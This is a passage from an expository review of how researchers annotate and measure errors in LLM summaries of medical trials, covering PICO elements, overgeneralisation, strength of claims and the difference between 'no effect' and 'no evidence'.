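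Experts can handle this case with three separate labels, for a missing comparator, an underspecified intervention and an inaccurate conclusion. But one bad simplification then counts as three faults, so a total of all labels would exaggerate the number of independent mistakes. Researchers who use separate labels should therefore also report how many summaries have at least one inaccurate conclusion.

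Two labels are still better than one, because with only one, annotators must treat "a diabetes drug" the same way everywhere. They must either call it an error even in a sentence that only describes what participants took, or accept it even in a claim about all diabetes drugs.

### A strict rule applied to 200 summaries

Otmakhova and colleagues had a good reason to be strict, because the texts they compared were almost entirely conclusions. They studied systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Two models, BART and LED, received a review's background section and the abstracts of up to 25 studies it cited, then wrote a conclusion for the review. The researchers compared 100 conclusions from each model with the reviewers' own. Both models are much older and weaker than current ones.

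Otmakhova and colleagues accepted a generated conclusion on PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome) only if it named the same population, intervention and outcome as the reviewers' conclusion, in the same words or a paraphrase. They left out the comparator, which only about 20% of the reviews' abstracts stated explicitly. They did not accept "analgesics" as a match for "acetaminophen", because they thought nobody should extend or narrow trial findings to other treatments, patients or outcomes.

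| Element | BART, correct | LED, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 83% | 86% |
| Intervention | 66% | 63% |
| Outcome | 79% | 68% |
| All three | 45% | 40% |

So more than half of the conclusions had at least one wrong element, most often the intervention. These are some of the typical faults:

| Fault | In the review | In the model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower population | Women | Women with pre-eclampsia |
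| Narrower intervention | Companion-type robots | "Robocat" |
| Narrower outcome | Preventing HPV | Preventing HPV 16/18 |
| Broader intervention | A new formulation of topical agents | Topical agents |
| Broader intervention | Nedocromil sodium | Inhaled corticosteroids |
| Reversed relation | Whether depressive symptoms disturb sleep | The effect of insomnia on depression |

Otmakhova and colleagues do not count these faults separately, so we cannot tell from their figures of 45% and 40% how many conclusions would have passed under a rule that accepted broader terms. One of their examples also shows how hard such a rule would be to apply. They list "inhaled corticosteroids" as the category to which nedocromil sodium belongs, but nedocromil is not a corticosteroid, so the model had named the wrong kind of drug. This makes no difference under the strict rule, which counts both vague and false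 descriptions as errors. With separate labels, an annotator who did not know the drug would record a false statement as a vague one.

The strict rule also depends on how precise the reference text is. One review concluded only that surgery was the "gold standard" for treating a skin cancer. The model's version was more specific than the reviewers' and named two outcomes, recurrence and cosmetic results, but the explanation of its errors still includes "underspecified outcome".

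### Descriptions narrower than the source

The strict rule is most convincing for narrower terms, because they add information rather than remove it, as broader terms do. Suppose a summary described the participants in the drug A trial as "older women with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease". If the trial recruited both sexes, this is false as a description of who took part. It is also unsupported as a description of the result unless the investigators analysed women separately, because an average for the whole group may not hold for women alone. Such a description is therefore inaccurate rather than underspecified.

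Narrower descriptions can also make a finding look less useful than it is. In one review from Otmakhova and colleagues' sample, exercise lowered the odds of diabetes and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The model's summary reported the benefit only for women at high risk of gestational diabetes. A doctor who relied on that summary might not recommend exercise to other pregnant patients.

Overly narrow terms are probably more common in summaries of many studies than in summaries of one, because a model summarising many studies can take a detail from one and apply it to the whole review. About a third of the conclusions contained details from the individual studies. Most of that copying led to mistakes, and roughly half of those mistakes were overly narrow terms.

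### Overgeneralised conclusions in 4,900 summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest study of the opposite fault, overgeneralization. It is based on 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals covering several sciences. The 100 full articles all reported clinical studies.

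Two coders checked whether each text contained at least one of three forms of generalised conclusion:

- A generic, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied.
- A recommendation, such as advice that doctors should offer a treatment.

Peters and Chin-Yee then compared each summary with its original. They took the original text as the standard, reasoning that someone who asks for a summary wants what the text says. They did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

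For the 100 medical abstracts, the share of texts with a generalised conclusion was measured under two prompts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
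| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |

Asking for accuracy made most models generalise more and, across the study, nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may have made inaccuracies more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

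Summaries narrowed conclusions much less often than they broadened them. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3. Claude 2 was an exception. In the full set of 200 abstracts, it broadened the conclusions of 10 and narrowed those of 13.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The Live Science article *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained a generalised conclusion,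 for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the experts' share.

### How many of these were errors

In his blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures departures from an abstract's wording and cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious and that scientists go well beyond them in the discussion sections of their own papers. Readers expect some of that interpretation in a summary.

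The study's examples partly support him. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" and kept the population, the comparator and the outcome. The coders counted the change in tense as an overgeneralisation, but someone checking PICO elements would find nothing wrong.

Tense also seems to determine the main count. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown of overgeneralisations by type for the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense with every prompt (for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, 41 of 200 in both cases). This is probably because generics and recommendations are normally in the present tense too. The baseline also reflects journal style, since 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained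 a generalised conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from the other journals.

Other examples are more serious. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparator and the duration, and added a safety claim that was not in the abstract's conclusion and that a doctor could act on.

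The expert summaries are also evidence against Grawitch's view that generalising is simply part of summarising. They did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised, so people can write useful summaries without generalising more than the source. But specialists wrote these summaries for other clinicians, and writers with a lay audience might generalise more.

The percentages are therefore best read as rates of broader wording, not of medical error. Peters and Chin-Yee show that most of these models often dropped the grammatical signs that a result belongs to one study. It is unknown how often this would have misled a reader.

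One of their recommendations was that developers make models report results in the past tense. The 2026 survey on generics suggests that this would help experts more than patients. When a conclusion changed from a generic statement to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople did. Saying who was studied is probably a safer way to limit a claim.

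### Newer models

The ten models in the 2025 study are now out of date. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on its own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and he tested only one article. *Faithful by Design* provides some evidence from 2026 on clinical trials. It found that unsupported claims were common in summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and slightly more common in summaries for patients. However, its category of unsupported claims includes inventions as well as overgeneralisations.

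Evidence on more recent models comes from outside medicine. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied long research reports that models wrote from many online sources. A model judge scored each main claim from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond the evidence in the cited sources. On the largest set of questions, 27% of the claims by GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, the level that Singha Roy and colleagues regard as materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern was "scope expansion", in which a model stated a result from a particular setting as a general truth.

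These shares are rough, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. The task also differs from summarising an abstract, because the models often had not read what they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited pages and relied on search results for the rest.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Sonnet 5 the full text of those sources and instructed it to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 25%. Either the instructions or the full text alone helped less. A specific instruction about the strength of claims may therefore work where a general request for accuracy failed in 2025, although the models, tasks and measures all differed.

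## What a summary must say about each PICO element

An annotator who calls a description underspecified is comparing it with a list of details it should contain, even if nobody has written the list down. For example, "adults with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" fully describes the participants in the drug A trial if the list covers only their illnesses, but is underspecified if the list also covers their age and number.

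Researchers have used different methods to decide which details a summary must give about each PICO element. Shaib and colleagues let their annotators judge whether an element was underspecified, and only then choose from a set of reasons. Otmakhova and colleagues in effect used the reviewers' own conclusion as the list, so a summary had to match whatever detail that conclusion contained. Joseph and colleagues wrote a short list for FACTPICO. Committees of trial specialists have compiled longer lists for people who report trials. Trienes and colleagues used the questions of an imagined patient instead of a list.

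### FACTPICO's scale and critical descriptors

The 115 abstracts in FACTPICO are a random sample from an existing collection of trial reports. Joseph and colleagues first excluded any with a human-written plain-language summary in PubMed, a large database of medical papers, because it might have been in the models' training data. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each summarised every abstract, and two senior medical students rated the 345 summaries on this scale. The examples are invented.

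| Rating | Meaning | Example for the comparator of the drug A trial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mentioned and described accurately | "Drug A lowered HbA1c more than placebo did." |
| 3 | Described somewhat inaccurately or vaguely | "Drug A lowered HbA1c more than the control treatment did." |
| 2 | Described with severe inaccuracies, or without critical descriptors, or both | "Drug A lowered HbA1c more than metformin did." |
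| 1 | Missing | "Drug A lowered HbA1c." |
| N/A | The study has no such element | None, because the trial has a comparator |

The "not applicable" option also covered descriptions of trials that had not yet started.

The order of the two lowest ratings is debatable because the false sentence about metformin scores higher than the true sentence with no comparator. Guessing at an element instead of leaving it out can therefore raise a summary's average.

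The difference between a 3 and a 2 often depends on critical descriptors, which Joseph and colleagues define as characteristics "absolutely crucial to understanding the study". They gave the students this list:

| Element | Critical descriptors | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Demographics; the specific condition | Diabetic males; healthy adults |
| Intervention | The summary presents it as the intervention and distinguishes it from the comparator | Aspirin |
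| Comparator | The summary presents it as what the intervention is compared with and distinguishes it from the intervention | Placebo |
| Outcome | The primary outcomes | Mortality; duration of headache |

The list requires little detail. "Healthy adults" gives no number of participants and "aspirin" gives no dose, so neither detail seems to be critical. But Joseph and colleagues say that the population element includes the number of participants, and the students sometimes criticized a summary for omitting it. One complained that a summary of a kidney transplant trial left out "the size of population".

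### Scores by element

| Element | Alpaca | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3.77 | 3.56 |
| Intervention | 3.70 | 3.52 |
| Reported findings | 3.46 | 3.25 |
| Comparator | 3.42 | 3.20 |
| Population | 3.30 | 3.12 |
| Average | 3.53 | 3.33 |

Llama-2 came last, with an average of 3.00. Alpaca beat GPT-4 by about 0.2 points on every row.

Copying explains most of this, because a copied phrase keeps its descriptors. On ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how far two texts share the same sequences of words, Alpaca's summaries scored 0.479 against their abstracts, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4's and 0.136 for Llama-2's. A model that rewrites "patients with inoperable chronic thromboembolic pulmonary hypertension" for a child has to drop some of those words, and each omission can lose a point.

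Joseph and colleagues also gave the models different instructions. They asked GPT-4 to summarise each abstract in language a fifth grader could understand, but asked Alpaca to rewrite it so that non-native speakers of English would find it easier, which calls for much less simplification. The scores therefore compare two tasks as well as two models. Alpaca's summaries averaged 171 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 163, so length doesn't explain Alpaca's lead. Llama-2's summaries averaged 116 tokens, which may have lowered its scores.

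Both models did worst on the population and the comparator. A model that copies sentences word for word still loses the details in the sentences it leaves out. Abstracts usually describe participants and control groups in the methods section, where Trienes and colleagues found the most information loss.

### Population

If a summary describes the participants in the drug A trial as "adults with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" but leaves out that they were all 60 or over, the omission should be rated 2, because demographics are on the FACTPICO list. In practice, the students might well have rated it 3.

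The raters gave a 3 to a GPT-4 summary of a diet trial that called the participants "individuals who were overweight". The abstract described 738 overweight or obese adults with an average age of 60, and the student rater noted that the summary left out age, body mass index and genotype. Another summary got a 2 for saying only "patients", when the abstract specified people in the two healthiest classes that anaesthetists use to judge fitness for surgery. Joseph and colleagues also show a summary of a nicotine vaccine trial that got a 2 for writing "people" instead of "smokers". That seems harsh, because the summary reports that some of these people "were more successful in quitting smoking", so a reader could work out that they smoked.

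In these cases the students apparently treated the medical condition as critical and age as desirable, although the list ranks them equally. That is reasonable in many trials. But in the drug A trial, a 45-year-old with both illnesses would think the sentence was about people like them, even though the trial included nobody of that age. The age limit belongs on the list for both doctors and patients.

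### Intervention

"Drug A, taken daily" is a complete description by the FACTPICO list, even though it omits the dose of 10 mg and the duration of 24 weeks, because it names the treatment and can't be confused with placebo. The students' ratings are consistent with this. For example, the summary of the nicotine vaccine trial omitted the doses tested, 200 and 400 micrograms, but the student rated the intervention as accurate.

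Dose matters more when a trial compares doses of the same drug. In a trial of haloperidol, a drug for psychosis, one group took 20 mg a day and the other 5 mg. GPT-4 wrote that the researchers compared "bigger or smaller amounts" of the drug. The student gave this a 3, objecting that a smaller amount could be any dose. Alpaca's summary of a hepatitis C trial said that patients received 24 or 48 weeks of treatment but didn't name the two drugs. The student gave it a 2 because the treatment "could be anything".

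If the drug A trial had compared 10 mg with 5 mg, a summary for any reader would need both figures. With a placebo as the comparator, a summary for doctors still needs the dose, because they cannot prescribe drug A based on the result without it, but a summary for patients can leave it out because they do not choose the dose.

### Comparator

The comparator is awkward to describe in plain language. If a summary of a diabetes trial calls the placebo a "sugar pill", some readers could conclude that the comparison group had higher blood sugar because it was eating sugar. "A pill with no medicine in it" avoids this problem. In a summary of a heart surgery trial, GPT-4 changed "saline" to "saltwater". The students rated this vague, although the word is accurate and easier to understand than the original. Joseph and colleagues list it among their edge cases.

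More often, summaries omit the comparator. A summary by Alpaca begins "We compared the effects of riociguat", a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. It describes the patients in detail but doesn't mention that the other group took a placebo.

Researchers disagree about whether to check for this at all:

| Scheme | Treatment of the comparator |
|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | A question of its own |
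| Shaib and colleagues | A possible reason for calling the intervention underspecified |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | Left out |

Few of the review abstracts that Otmakhova and colleagues examined named the comparator. They explain that it is usually a placebo or no treatment, which authors imply without stating. An annotator cannot fault a model for omitting what the reference text also omits. But this argument fails for the 11% of reviews in their sample that ranked several treatments or chose the best one, because such a result means nothing without the alternatives.

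The case for asking about the comparator separately from the intervention is stronger in reports of single trials. FACTPICO's comparator scores are about 0.3 points below its intervention scores for both Alpaca and GPT-4, a difference that a combined rating could have hidden.

A summary's conclusion can depend on which comparator it uses. GPT-4's summary of the folate trial leaves out the group that received general advice on healthy eating. Instead, it reports that people with the risk gene ate no more folate than people without it, and concludes that knowing about the gene did not improve anyone's diet.

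A reader cannot tell from a summary that compares only people with and without the gene whether personalised advice changed folate intake, because the summary omits the group that received general advice. Suppose that people who learned their gene results ate 300 micrograms of folate a day, whether or not they had the gene. The summary would show no difference between them. Personalised advice would have raised intake by 50 micrograms if the general-advice group ate 250, but would have made no difference if that group also ate 300.

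Joseph and colleagues describe the comparator here as missing. An annotator could also defend calling it inaccurate, because the summary replaces it with another comparison, which investigators could not have randomised because people are born with their genes.

### Outcome

A summary of the drug A trial might report the fall in HbA1c but omit episodes of low blood sugar. It would still satisfy the FACTPICO list, because HbA1c is the primary outcome. Under the annotation guidelines, a summary can still count as factual if the outcomes it omits are "non-critical for the experiment" and the abstract does not mention them any further. The students recorded separately whether a summary covered every outcome, so they could note an omission without lowering the rating.

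That rule does not excuse the omission, because the abstract reports that episodes of low blood sugar did not differ significantly. The episodes also belong in the summary for a medical reason, since doctors and patients would want to weigh this danger against the benefit.

The students sometimes expected a summary to cover more than the primary outcomes. Llama-2 summarised a malaria trial as showing that one treatment was better than another at preventing recurrence. The student gave this summary a 2 because it left out side effects, recovery time and survival, which the student considered more important. Another student might have accepted it, since the abstract's claim of superiority was based on recurrence.

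The rule is also hard to apply when the abstract does not identify the primary outcome, because the annotator has to guess which outcomes are critical. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* examined 182 abstracts and found that only 5.5% clearly defined a primary outcome, though pediatric dentistry may be an extreme case.

A summary can mention an outcome but describe it too vaguely. In a trial of an exercise programme, men's quality of life improved on a standard questionnaire, and GPT-4 wrote that they "felt better". The student called this vague because it did not say what feeling better meant. "Reported a better quality of life" would have been just as easy to read. The leniency about omitted outcomes may be one reason this element scored highest.

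### Reporting standards as ready-made lists

CONSORT for Abstracts is a checklist of the details readers need from a trial abstract. To develop it, Hopewell and colleagues invited 109 people to rate 27 candidate items in a three-round survey, and 26 experts then discussed the results at a meeting. The final checklist includes the essential features of both treatments, such as dose and duration, and when investigators measured the primary outcome. An abstract should also include a statement if the trial found no important harms.

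TIDieR, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication, covers only treatments, but in more depth. Its 12 items include who provided the treatment, where, how much was given, and whether it was tailored to each person. *Getting messier with TIDieR* presents it as a template for treatments other than drugs, whereas *Assessing the reporting quality of physical activity programs in randomized controlled trials* notes that it also suits drug treatments. Under the 2025 CONSORT guideline by Hopewell and colleagues, which incorporates parts of TIDieR, full trial reports should describe both treatments in enough detail for others to replicate them.

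Shaib, Joseph and Otmakhova and their colleagues do not cite either standard, and their lists differ from CONSORT for Abstracts in several places:

| Detail | CONSORT for Abstracts | Shaib and colleagues, technical | Shaib and colleagues, plain-language | FACTPICO critical descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Required for each group | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Dose | Required | Listed | Not listed | Only if it distinguishes the groups |
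| Duration of treatment | Required | Covered by "other important detail" | Not listed | Only if it distinguishes the groups |
| Time of measurement | Required for the primary outcome | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Secondary outcomes | Important harms only | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

With a published standard, annotators do not have to invent their own, and researchers in different places can use the same one. The checklist would need some changes first, because it is meant for authors, who know everything about their trial, while a summariser has only the abstract. In the dentistry abstracts, 90.1% described the treatment for each group but only 6.0% gave the setting, so an annotator should first cross off any item the abstract does not report.

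Length also limits what a summary can include. Hopewell and colleagues found that an abstract needs 250 to 300 words to cover every item in their checklist, and GPT-4's summaries were far shorter. The checklist reflects the people who made it. Of the survey respondents, 40% were methodologists and 22% were health professionals, and the published breakdown has no category for patients.

It would be reasonable to require a technical summary to give the number of participants, dose, duration and important harms. A plain-language summary of the drug A trial could leave out the 10 mg dose. It should keep the duration, because diabetes usually lasts for life and a 24-week trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts that long. Whether it should include the number of participants is less clear. European law requires the number in lay summaries, and "240 people" takes little space, but many lay readers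 may not know whether 240 is a lot.

*Self-management interventions for skin care in people with a spinal cord injury*, a review that used the TIDieR checklist to judge how well researchers had described their treatments, coded each item as either fully reported or not, so incomplete information received the same code as no information. An annotator who used TIDieR with this scoring method could not distinguish underspecified items from missing ones.

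### Questions that a reader can no longer answer

Trienes and colleagues found lost detail without using a fixed list. They had three linguistics students with experience of medical texts write questions and answers for an imagined patient. For each question, the students highlighted the passage in the abstract that contained the answer, along with any vague phrase that replaced it in GPT-4's simplified version.

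Each question had to make sense to someone who had read only the simplified text. For example, one abstract reported that electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) made arm exercise more effective both in a single session and over repeated sessions, but the simplified version left out these timeframes. The question "On what timeframes does EMS improve training?" is acceptable, but "Did EMS improve training in acute and chronic applications?" is not, because it reveals a distinction the reader has not seen.

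The same rule applies to the sentence "Drug A lowered blood sugar in older adults with diabetes," which leaves out kidney disease and the exact age limit. A reader has no reason to ask about kidney disease, but could ask "Who was allowed to take part?" The answer would supply both details.

Trienes and colleagues sorted 120 of the questions by topic. These are some of the groups:

| What the question asked about | Share of questions |
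|---|---|
| How investigators measured the outcome | 14.2% |
| Dose, quantity or frequency of treatment | 7.5% |
| Demographics of the participants | 7.5% |
| Criteria for taking part | 3.3% |

They rarely found a whole topic missing from a simplified text. Most of the questions were about missing details of something the text already mentioned, so in PICO terms the usual fault was underspecification.

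The largest group in the table concerns a detail that FACTPICO does not list as critical. One simplified abstract about exercise games for people with Parkinson's disease said that the investigators used tests called LOS, OLS, BBS and TUG. An annotator with a checklist could mark the outcome as present because the summary names every test. But a patient would learn nothing from the abbreviations, and one of the questions about this text was what they meant.

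Researchers using this method can count losses but cannot say what share of the necessary detail a summary contains, because there is no fixed number of questions that someone could ask about a trial. The count also depends on who is asking, because two annotators with the same abstract often highlighted different passages. A fixed list is therefore better for comparing models. The questions would help researchers draw up that list, since a detail that annotators ask about in trial after trial probably belongs on it. Patients would be better judges of what they need to know than linguists imagining them, but Trienes and colleagues did not test the questions on patients.

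## Results, strength of evidence and added explanations

A summary can get all four PICO elements right and still misreport what the trial found, as in this summary of the drug A trial: "In 240 adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, investigators compared 10 mg of drug A daily for 24 weeks with placebo. HbA1c fell no further on drug A than on placebo, and episodes of low blood sugar did not differ significantly." In fact, HbA1c fell 0.6 percentage points more on drug A. An annotator who checked only the PICO elements would miss this error because none of them covers the findings.

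Several schemes therefore add categories for the findings and for content absent from the source. Each sentence in this table could come after a perfect description of the trial.

| Sentence in the summary | Category | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "HbA1c fell no further on drug A than on placebo." | Direction | The trial found a benefit |
| "Drug A might lower HbA1c, but this is very uncertain." | Strength of claim | The abstract reports the fall without this doubt |
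| "There is no evidence on whether drug A affects episodes of low blood sugar." | No effect or no evidence | The investigators measured the episodes and found no significant difference |
| "Drug A makes the kidneys remove more sugar." | Added information | The abstract does not explain how the drug works |

### Direction

Direction is whether a text reports that a treatment helps, harms or makes no difference. Older datasets instead recorded whether the treatment increased, decreased or did not change the outcome. *MS²* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) used labels of this kind for the 20,000 systematic reviews that supplied the data for Otmakhova and colleagues' study. But a decrease can be good or bad. For example, one review noted that taking vitamin B12 by mouth avoids the discomfort, inconvenience and cost of monthly injections, a benefit labelled "decreases".

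Otmakhova and colleagues replaced the three labels with "positive effect", "negative effect" and "no effect". In their example, one conclusion linked NIV (non-invasive ventilation, a form of breathing support) to "an improvement in mortality" and another credited it with "reducing mortality". The two agree, but an annotator using the older labels could record an increase for the first and a decrease for the second. Both are positive under the new labels, which also suit questions where nothing rises or falls, such as how well a diagnostic test works.

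Annotators have to know whether an increase or a decrease in an outcome is good. This is easy for HbA1c, but for weight it depends on the trial, since weight loss is a benefit in a trial of an obesity drug and usually a harm in a trial of chemotherapy.

### Strength of claim

Strength of claim is how certain a text makes the finding sound. Otmakhova and colleagues call it "modality" and distinguish five levels. The examples are invented.

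| Level | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | Emphatic wording, or an appeal to good evidence | "High-quality evidence shows that drug A lowers HbA1c." |
| Moderate claim | A plain statement | "Drug A lowers HbA1c." |
| Weak claim | A hedge, or a comment on unreliable or mixed evidence | "Drug A may lower HbA1c." |
| No evidence | The writer cannot draw a conclusion | "There is insufficient evidence to tell whether drug A lowers HbA1c." |
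| No claim | The writer names the question but does not answer it | "This trial examined the effect of drug A on HbA1c." |

Strength of evidence has a separate category because doctors should not read in a summary that a treatment works when studies report only that it may. Strength is also independent of the direction of the effect and of statistical significance. A small trial can find a significant benefit that its investigators still doubt, and reviewers can be very confident that a treatment does nothing. Otmakhova and colleagues quote a review that found "strong evidence of no significant difference" between acupuncture and sham acupuncture.

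The five levels describe wording, and Otmakhova and colleagues do not establish how well the wording matches the quality of the evidence. "Drug A lowers HbA1c" is a moderate claim whether the trial had 20 participants or 20,000. A model may not be able to assess that quality by itself. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight (downloadable) models to grade the evidence behind short clinical claims on a four-level scale. Their stated grades were no better than chance. The models were given the claims without the underlying studies, so this does not show that they misread abstracts that state their uncertainty. It does suggest that a summariser should not be trusted to add the missing caution when an abstract does not report the quality of its evidence.

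### "No effect" and "no evidence"

"No effect" means researchers looked for a difference and concluded there was none. "No evidence" means they could not draw a conclusion because studies were missing, poor or contradictory. A patient might sensibly stop taking a drug that has no effect, but a lack of evidence is mainly a reason to want better studies.

Otmakhova and colleagues suggest telling claims of no effect from statements of insufficient evidence by trying to add a hedge such as "probably". "Drug A probably has no effect on episodes of low blood sugar" makes sense because the hedge softens a claim about the drug. "There is insufficient evidence to tell" already expresses uncertainty and makes no claim about the drug to soften. Someone could still write "there is probably insufficient evidence", but the doubt would then concern the state of the research, not the drug. Even with this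 test, some of the study's annotators struggled to tell the two apart.

The software that labelled the findings in MS² had no label for missing evidence. Reviewers studying vitamin B12 wrote that its effect in patients with severe neurological symptoms had "not yet been adequately documented", and the software labelled this "no change". That label made up 57% of those it gave to the reviews, and an unknown number of these may reflect missing evidence rather than a finding of no effect.

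Results that are not statistically significant are harder still. Yun and colleagues reproduce the abstract of a trial that compared treatment A with comparator B in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The cancer progressed at 0.92 times the rate on treatment A, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The data are therefore compatible with a rate anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher on treatment A. Strictly, the trial did not establish that treatment A was "as effective as" the comparator, as the original abstract says, or "not more effective", as the neutral version says. "The trial found no significant difference" is safer than either.

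The same caution applies to drug A. The abstract reports that episodes of low blood sugar did not differ significantly, and a model might turn this into "drug A does not cause low blood sugar". With only 240 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest increase. An annotator using Otmakhova and colleagues' categories would probably still pass the sentence on direction, because the label "no effect" replaced "no significant difference", and on strength, because both sentences are plain statements.

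The abstract may also contain spin, especially if the trial failed to confirm its hypothesis. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of such trials, depending on the medical field.

### Why direction looked easy

These are Otmakhova and colleagues' results for the 100 conclusions from each model, BART and LED.

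| Correct on | BART | LED |
|---|---|---|
| PICO | 45% | 40% |
| Direction | 77% | 75% |
| Strength of claim | 45% | 44% |
| All three | 9% | 8% |

The score for direction, the models' apparent strength, overstates how well they did because Otmakhova and colleagues counted direction only where both the model and the reviewers had made a claim. The percentages in their breakdown fit 62 conclusions for BART and 55 for LED, so more than a third of the sample was left out.

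Most of the remaining reviews had positive findings. According to the same breakdown, a program that labeled every treatment helpful without reading any studies would have been right about 76% of the time on BART's set and 73% on LED's. In that breakdown, BART scored 79% and LED 71% (slightly different from their headline scores), so neither model clearly beat this strategy.

When reviews found no effect, BART still reported a benefit in 9 of 12 cases and LED in all 14. One review found no clear long-term benefits or harms from adding certain fatty acids to formula milk for preterm infants, but the model's conclusion was that the supplement "is safe and of benefit to preterm infants". A test set full of positive findings would also make a current model look more accurate than it is. A fairer test would include as many negative and null findings as positive ones, or at least report scores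 for each separately.

The models' most common mistake about strength of evidence was to report that there was none when the reviewers had made a moderate or weak claim. The phrase "There is insufficient evidence to support" appeared in 25% of BART's conclusions for the test reviews and 19% of LED's, which suggests that it came more from training than from the studies. LED also often made no claim. For a review of acupuncture for jaw pain, it wrote only that this was the first systematic review of the subject, whereas the reviewers had concluded that acupuncture was a reasonable addition to treatment.

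Some of the same researchers later had annotators judge 597 conclusions from six systems, in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023). The systems ranked in the same order on direction as on strength, and Wang and colleagues suggest that future annotators could drop one of the two, probably strength.

This would save work if the only goal were to rank systems. But two measures can rank six systems identically and still differ on which summaries are faulty. BART scored 77% on one measure and 45% on the other, so the two can diverge widely even for a single model. Checking whether summaries overstate their evidence still requires a separate question about strength.

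### Checking one result at a time

Most trials report several results, and a summary can get some right and others wrong. For FACTPICO, Joseph and colleagues therefore had annotators judge each result separately. They used abstracts in which earlier researchers had marked the spans that state results. For each span, an annotator looked for the same result in the summary and rated it accurate, vague or slightly inaccurate, inaccurate, or not mentioned.

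The abstract of the drug A trial would have two marked spans, one for HbA1c and one for low blood sugar. The summary at the start of this section would be rated "inaccurate" on HbA1c and "accurate" on low blood sugar. Separate ratings are more useful than one rating for all the findings, because an editor can see which result to correct. However, they don't show whether an inaccurate result has the wrong direction or the wrong strength.

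Because this is a recall check, the marked spans would not direct the annotator to a result the model had invented, such as fewer heart attacks on drug A. Joseph and colleagues asked two further questions to cover such cases, one about added information and one about contradictions between the texts.

One real contradiction resembles the false summary of the drug A trial. Investigators compared keyhole surgery with open surgery on the kidney's outlet. Patients needed an average of 107 mg of a painkiller after keyhole surgery, compared with 682 mg after open surgery. Llama-2's summary had the right treatments and outcome but reversed the result, stating that keyhole surgery "needs more medicine to help with pain".

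Other contradictions were matters of degree. The investigators called keyhole surgery an "emerging standard of care", and GPT-4 changed this to "becoming the best choice". One annotator marked the change as an exaggeration, but another might accept it as ordinary simplification. Agreement on contradictions was poor, and Joseph and colleagues left them out of the main benchmark.

### Too much certainty, or too little

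Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, put reversed results and misplaced certainty in the same family. They asked GPT-3.5 and an early version of ChatGPT to summarise the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews in four sentences each. Six specialists, one for each medical field, scored the summaries and explained any low scores. Tang and colleagues then sorted the explanations into three types of error:

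- **Misinterpretation** is either a contradiction or a "certainty illusion", in which the summary sounds more or less certain than the source. In one contradiction, a summary called a class of drugs effective against psychosis in dementia, although the review had found a negligible effect.
- **Fabrication** is a statement that the source neither supports nor refutes. One summary claimed that exercise could improve quality of life in people with chronic neck pain, an outcome the review did not mention.
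- **Attribute errors** concern details outside the key elements of the review's question, such as giving the number of trials as four when there were two.

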